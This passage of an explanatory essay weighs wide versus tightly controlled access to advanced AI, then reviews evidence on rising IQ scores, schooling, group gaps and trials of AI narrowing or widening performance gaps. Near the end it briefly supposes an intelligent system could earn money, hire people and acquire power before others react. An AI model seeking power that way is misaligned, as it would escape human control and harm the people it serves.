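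According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. These evaluators could report that a restriction was unfair, but nothing in the plan lets them overrule it.

### Should access be wide or tightly controlled?

Mark Zuckerberg argued for wide access to AI in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta still published its best models. He claimed that open models prevent a few companies from holding all the power. He also thought wide access would be safer, because large institutions could hold off smaller attackers with the same technology. For example, a bank and a thief may both download GLM-5.3, but the bank can run it on a thousand times as many chips and find most of the flaws in its own systems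 first.

This works when the defender's main task is to search harder than the attacker. It works much less well against an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes months to test and distribute no matter how many chips the defenders have. Meta also had a commercial interest in open models when Zuckerberg wrote the essay.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who do not sell an AI model, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that stopping the spread of AI would require restricting it to very few developers, which would create single points of failure. If one of those developers were careless or corrupt, or if its model's weights leaked, the rest of society would be unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences elsewhere, for instance by securing software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials.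 But such defences take time to build, and new AI abilities may arrive first.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined physicists discovering how to make nuclear weapons from easily available materials. Civilisation could hardly survive if everyone were free to use the discovery, because some people would want to destroy a city. Such a world would need very effective policing and international cooperation to be safe. If an AI model could guide anyone through building a comparable weapon, publishing its weights would put us in a similar position.

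We can illustrate this with invented numbers. If a million people had such a model and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for a massacre, the chance of at least one massacre in a year would be 63%. If only 50 organisations had it and each had the same chance of doing so, the chance of at least one would be 0.005%.

But limiting access to a small group creates a different danger. If each of the 50 organisations had a 1% chance per year of using its position to seize power or spy on a whole population, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is about 39%. Bostrom recognised that the surveillance needed to prevent attacks could also help a tyrant. Whether wide access or tight control is safer depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of misuse is, and nobody has good estimates of either. The answer could also differ between abilities, since tight control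 makes more sense for designing viruses than for writing software or translating documents.

Evidence from actual misuse doesn't settle whether to restrict access to advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a 154-page report on abuses of AI that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cybercrime, influence campaigns and weapons development. Anthropic could not have cut off these users if they had downloaded the model's weights. But one case involved the surveillance of 25 million SIM cards, which sounds more like the work of an already powerful organisation than of a lone criminal. Keeping models out of the public's hands would do little against such a user if it could get approved access.

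People who favour control also disagree about who should have it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators. President Donald Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Four of the five run companies that would keep much of their control under their own proposals.

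### Wide use and narrow control

The layers look very different side by side:

| Layer | Who holds it | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly five US companies | 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| Frontier models | A few developers, all in US companies | Every frontier model since 2023 |
| Restricted abilities | Organisations that the developer selects | A small group for each model |
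| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them, though few can run the largest | Unknown, because nobody can count the copies |
| Use | 18.8% of working-age people | 33.0% in the United States, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates |

A country can rank near the top in one layer and much lower in another. The United States dominates chips and frontier models but ranks 21st in use, and none of the 20 countries ahead of it has produced a frontier model since 2023. If people in those countries lost access to American models, they would have to use open-weight models that are months behind, and would still need chips to run them.

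Users also share computing power unevenly, which user counts don't show. Anthropic had over 30,000 AI agents doing its own research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and about half to run its products for around a billion people.

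## Can ability be spread evenly across people?

Giving everyone the same AI would not by itself make people equally able. But ability can change a lot across a whole population. Average scores on mental tests rose greatly during the twentieth century, long before chatbots existed.

### A century of rising scores

Test publishers periodically reset the average IQ to 100, so a rise in scores is easy to miss. Researchers can detect one by giving the same people an old version of a test and a new one. People usually score higher on the old version because it compares them with an earlier generation that did worse. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that the political scientist James Flynn found a 14-point rise in the United States between 1932 and 1978. Other researchers found similar gains in most of the world, and psychologists named the pattern the Flynn effect. *The secular trend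 of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that estimate the rise at about three points a decade.

At that rate, scores rise 30 points in a century. IQ has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 15 points, so this is a rise of two standard deviations. An average person today would have been in the top 2–3% a hundred years ago. An average person then would score about 70 today, low enough for a psychologist to consider diagnosing intellectual disability. The same score can't mean the same thing in both generations, because that would make half of our great-grandparents disabled, which hardly anyone believes.

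Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. In Germany, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that secondary school students' reasoning about shapes declined, although such skills had typically improved most in earlier decades. The American evidence conflicts. Reason cites a review in which scores kept rising at the old rate until 2014, while *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* lists reports of both a slowdown and a reversal.

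### Norwegian brothers

One proposed explanation for the decline was that people with low scores were having more children. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using scores from a military service test taken by nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

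Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers. If the Hansens' sons all score 110 and the Olsens' sons all score 90, the average is 100 when each family has two sons. If the Hansens have one son and the Olsens have four, the average falls to 94, although no son scores lower than his brothers. If schools got worse, younger brothers would score lower than older ones within each family.

| Men born | Yearly change between families | Yearly change between brothers |
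|---|---|---|
| 1962–1975 | +0.18 points | +0.20 points |
| 1975–1991 | −0.34 points | −0.33 points |

The two trends are almost identical, so differences in who has children can explain very little of either the rise or the fall. But the match depends on statistical adjustments. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that a simpler method gives a substantially smaller decline between brothers than between families. They adjusted for the tendency of very high scorers' brothers to be closer to average, and for changes in how much later-born sons lag behind their older brothers. They also found that more men had missing scores towards the end of the period and that their brothers tended to score low, so the real decline was steeper than the raw averages show.

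These adjustments are reasonable, and the study is strong evidence that something in the environment changed. It does not identify the cause, which could include schools, nutrition, health or the media. The figures also cover only men with two Norwegian-born parents, so they can't show whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the best-supported environmental cause of higher scores. Children who score well tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing more and less educated people would exaggerate the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people, all from studies that tried to avoid this bias.

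| Comparison | Gain per extra year of school | Average age at the test |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar scores earlier in life but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 points | 63 |
| People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 points | 48 |
| Children just old enough to start school and those just too young | 5.2 points | 10 |

One of the laws was a Norwegian reform in the 1960s that added two years of compulsory school. Municipalities adopted it at different times, so researchers could compare similar places with and without it. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year.

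The estimate of 5.2 points is the least useful for judging lasting effects, because the children were still at school, many of the tests covered what their teachers had just taught, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed children into adulthood. The gains from longer compulsory schooling did seem to last, with no sign of fading in people tested at 71.

If average schooling rose by six years over a century and each year added two points, schooling would account for 12 of the 30 points. This is a rough illustration, because nobody has established whether the gains from successive years simply add up.

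If everyone gains 12 points, the average rises but every gap between two people stays the same. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob leave open whether disadvantaged children gain more or less than others from a year of school. But extending schooling to people who would have missed it can narrow gaps even if each year helps everyone equally. When a law raises the leaving age from 14 to 16, a child who would have left at 14 gains about four points, while one who would have stayed anyway gains nothing.

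### Did general ability rise?

If these gains came from a rise in g, the common factor in people's test scores, scores should have risen most on the tests that correlate most strongly with g. Suppose vocabulary correlates with g at 0.8 and puzzles at 0.6. If average g rose by one standard deviation and nothing else changed, vocabulary scores would rise by 0.8 standard deviations and puzzle scores by 0.6. But *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that, over the twentieth century, scores on tests of solving new problems rose about twice as much as scores on tests of acquired knowledge.

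Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked this prediction with 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took IQ tests between 1957 and 1999, at ages 7 to 15. Scores rose clearly, but the gains on individual subtests didn't match those subtests' correlations with g. Scores on tasks such as arranging blocks rose more than predicted, and scores on verbal tasks rose less.

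Some researchers therefore call the Flynn effect "hollow", meaning people got better at particular tests without becoming more intelligent. Others reply that better conditions let people specialise, so we should expect uneven gains. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. The weaker correlations don't by themselves show that the gains were hollow, because correlations don't depend on averages. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the strength of the correlations doesn't directly reveal the average level of g.

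Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also could not tell whether schooling raises g, because nearly all the studies they reviewed analyzed scores on separate tests. But they found gains in every broad category of ability, which is some evidence that the effect is more than practice at one kind of question. A gain that leaves g unchanged can still be valuable. Someone who gets better at reading diagrams can do more jobs, even if their vocabulary doesn't improve.

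### Gaps between populations

Average test scores often differ between countries, social classes or ethnic groups. On its own, such a gap shows only that one group did better on a particular test at a particular time. It does not show that the groups differ in ability, much less why they would.

Comparing ability across groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If 10 of 50 questions use words that only one group learned at school, two equally good reasoners could differ by up to ten marks. Researchers look for such questions by comparing people from the two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test. The German test of shapes passed this kind of check for students in different years, but that doesn't show it would work the same way in another country.

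Even a real difference in averages reveals little about individuals. If two groups' average scores differ by five points, with the usual spread within each group, a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring group outscores one from the higher-scoring group about 41% of the time.

The cause of a gap is harder still to establish. People often appeal to heritability, the share of the differences within a population that genetic differences account for. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin used an example to show why this doesn't work. Two handfuls of genetically varied seed from the same sack grow in separate plots, one with a good nutrient solution and the other with a solution that has too little nitrate and no zinc. Every plant within a plot gets the same treatment, so differences in height within each plot are entirely genetic, and heritability is 100%. But the plants in the poor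 solution are shorter on average, and that difference is entirely environmental.

Lewontin was answering the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who thought that high heritability within groups made a genetic explanation of the gap between them more plausible. There is a serious argument for this view. Suppose genes account for 75% of the variance in IQ within a group. Environmental differences account for the other 25%, so their effects on IQ have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points. If a 15-point gap between groups were entirely environmental, the average environment in one group would have to be two standard deviations worse than in the other, which seems like a large difference.

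The Flynn effect shows that gaps of this size do arise without a genetic cause. At three points a decade, generations 50 years apart differ by 15 points, and their genes have hardly changed. The cause could also be something everyone in a group shares, as the plants shared a lack of zinc. Such a cause would add nothing to the differences within the group, so the calculation would miss it. To find out why two populations differ, researchers have to study what happens when conditions change, as with the school reforms.

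Gaps in IQ scores between countries may already be shrinking. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts the gains in some countries at seven or eight points a decade, and Giangrande and colleagues note that scores may be rising faster in developing countries while levelling off in richer ones.

### Does AI help weaker performers most?

AI could even out performance much faster than schooling, because people can use what a model has learned without learning it themselves. The first large workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), seemed to show this happening. It followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which is very old by today's standards.

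Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled agents, while the best agents worked slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else. If the best agents copy the assistant, future versions may have fewer new ideas to learn from.

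Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues summarise several trials with similar results in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) asked 444 professionals with degrees to write documents such as press releases. ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and made them much faster. The weakest writers gained most. In a trial with 758 consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

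These trials compared people in the same occupation, who usually have similar qualifications. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with more and less education. In late 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and some information about a business problem. The participants had to find the cause of the problem and reply to the email. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

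Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, so the gap fell to 0.14. This remaining gap was not reliably distinguishable from zero. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

Few participants got top marks even with AI, so little of the narrowing can be due to the best performers already being near full marks. Around 13% of those who were supposed to work without AI probably used it anyway, so AI may help slightly more than the trial measured. But the task was a single email that took about ten minutes and required no knowledge of a real company.

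A performance gap can also close because the best performers get worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which highly skilled creative workers did worse when AI wrote most of the text, because they stayed too close to its first draft. The customer support agents showed a mild version of this effect. Closing the gap this way doesn't help the top performers or their customers.

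### When stronger performers gain more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 people with small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice on WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. Over about the next two months, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit.

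The average combines two groups that fared differently. Businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have done about 15% better. The loss is fairly well established, but the gain is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.38 standard deviations. Still, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, so the assistant probably widened the gap.

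| Study | AI model | Weaker or less educated group | Stronger or more educated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | GPT-3 | 30% more problems resolved per hour | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality |
| Consulting | GPT-4 | 43% better | 17% better |
| Business email in Argentina | GPT-4.1 | 1.24 standard deviations better | 0.83 standard deviations better |
| Small businesses in Kenya | GPT-4 | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps 15% better |

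A later abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that struggling and stronger business owners asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues had at first thought that struggling owners asked about harder problems. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their own business.

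The same assistant could be worth far more to someone with good judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose it gives two business owners the same ten suggestions, of which three would raise profits by 10% and seven would lower them by 5%. An owner who picks one at random can expect profits to fall by 0.5%. An owner with good judgement, who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time, can expect them to rise by 7%.

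Better AI could reduce this advantage. If nine of the ten suggestions were good, the owner who chose at random would gain 8.5%, and one with perfect judgement would gain only 10%. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the Kenyan results may not hold today. But the quality of advice depends partly on local facts, such as whether a particular street has enough customers, and a better model won't have those facts unless the owner knows to mention them.

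Other evidence is also mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite research on more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced programmers got most of the benefit, and three field experiments in which less experienced ones gained more. *AI and jobs* concludes that less skilled people tend to gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people benefit more as tasks become complex and open-ended. This fits the trials quite well, although "open-ended" is a loose category that is tempting to apply after seeing the result.

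Skill at using AI may also become a new source of inequality. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), studying with AI narrowed the gaps between students with different grades and prior knowledge, but it opened a new gap between students who were good at working with AI and those who were not. Beginners gained more than others only if they used it well.

### What people can do without the AI

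All these results measure what people produce with AI, which may differ from what they can do alone. For example, a person with a calculator can get the right answer to a division problem without knowing how to divide.

After the task in the Argentine trial, everyone answered questions about the business problem without the AI assistant. Less educated people who had used the assistant during the task scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not. AI had closed about three-quarters of the gap between the education groups during the task. On the later questions, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used AI and 0.30 among the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, so AI may have closed about a third of the later gap or none of it.

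Even that may overstate what people learned. The questions came immediately after the task and covered the same problem, so participants could do better by remembering what the assistant had said. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they spent much time on the task, but only those who also spent longer did much better on the later questions. This comparison was not randomised, so people who spent longer may have differed in other ways.

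The customer support study followed people for longer and found stronger signs of learning. When the assistant broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before the company introduced it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. They had repeatedly seen good answers to similar problems and remained responsible for every conversation.

Other experiments found that AI help can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand Turkish high school students who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students with only their books, but then did 17% worse on an exam without it. A third group, whose version was designed to give hints rather than answers, improved even more during practice and did about as well on the exam as the students with only books. Judy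 Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar problem among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz about the tool, compared with 67% for the rest. Cruces and colleagues note that the harm in such experiments is concentrated among people who let the AI solve the problem for them.

Experienced people may lose skills too. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI to help with colonoscopies, their doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28% of patients. After the doctors had become used to AI, this fell to 22% when they worked without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

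Losing a skill can matter even if an AI is always there to do the task, though few people regret being unable to shoe a horse. A person who can't do a task also finds it hard to tell when the AI has done it badly. And someone who can only do their job with a rented model loses that ability if the owner withdraws access, whereas someone who learned to read at school can still read if the school closes.

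### Why equal tools can leave unequal results

Even if AI gave everyone equally good advice and nobody lost any skills, incomes and influence could still be very unequal, because people need other things to use the advice. An AI assistant may tell two women how to run a successful bakery, but only the one with savings can buy an oven. When good advice is easy to get, people who own ovens or shops on busy corners can charge more for them.

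Some rewards depend on how people rank against each other. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and AI makes all their applications equally good, there are still ten jobs. The employer has to choose in some other way, perhaps by calling a former colleague. An applicant who wrote well but knew nobody could end up worse off than before.

More equal performance doesn't guarantee more equal pay, either. If a newcomer with AI can do the work of an experienced agent, the company might hire more newcomers, pay the experienced agents less or replace them all with software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on whom the company hired, so we can't tell from their study which of these happened.

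Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes and more about how much power people allow it to have.

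The distinction is right, and it applies to people as well as machines. A tenant can be much cleverer than her landlord and still have to move out, because the landlord owns the house. The landlord would still own it if AI made them equally clever.

But one can accept the distinction and still think that intelligence is an important source of power. People used intelligence to invent the tools, though it took many generations. Something that could invent faster, earn money and hire people might acquire much of the power it lacked at the start. The two sides of the takeoff debate disagree about whether it could do so before others reacted.

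AI also makes it easier to turn power into intelligence. A rich person could always hire clever people, but they were scarce, needed years of training and could resign. With AI, the same money immediately buys more copies of a model.
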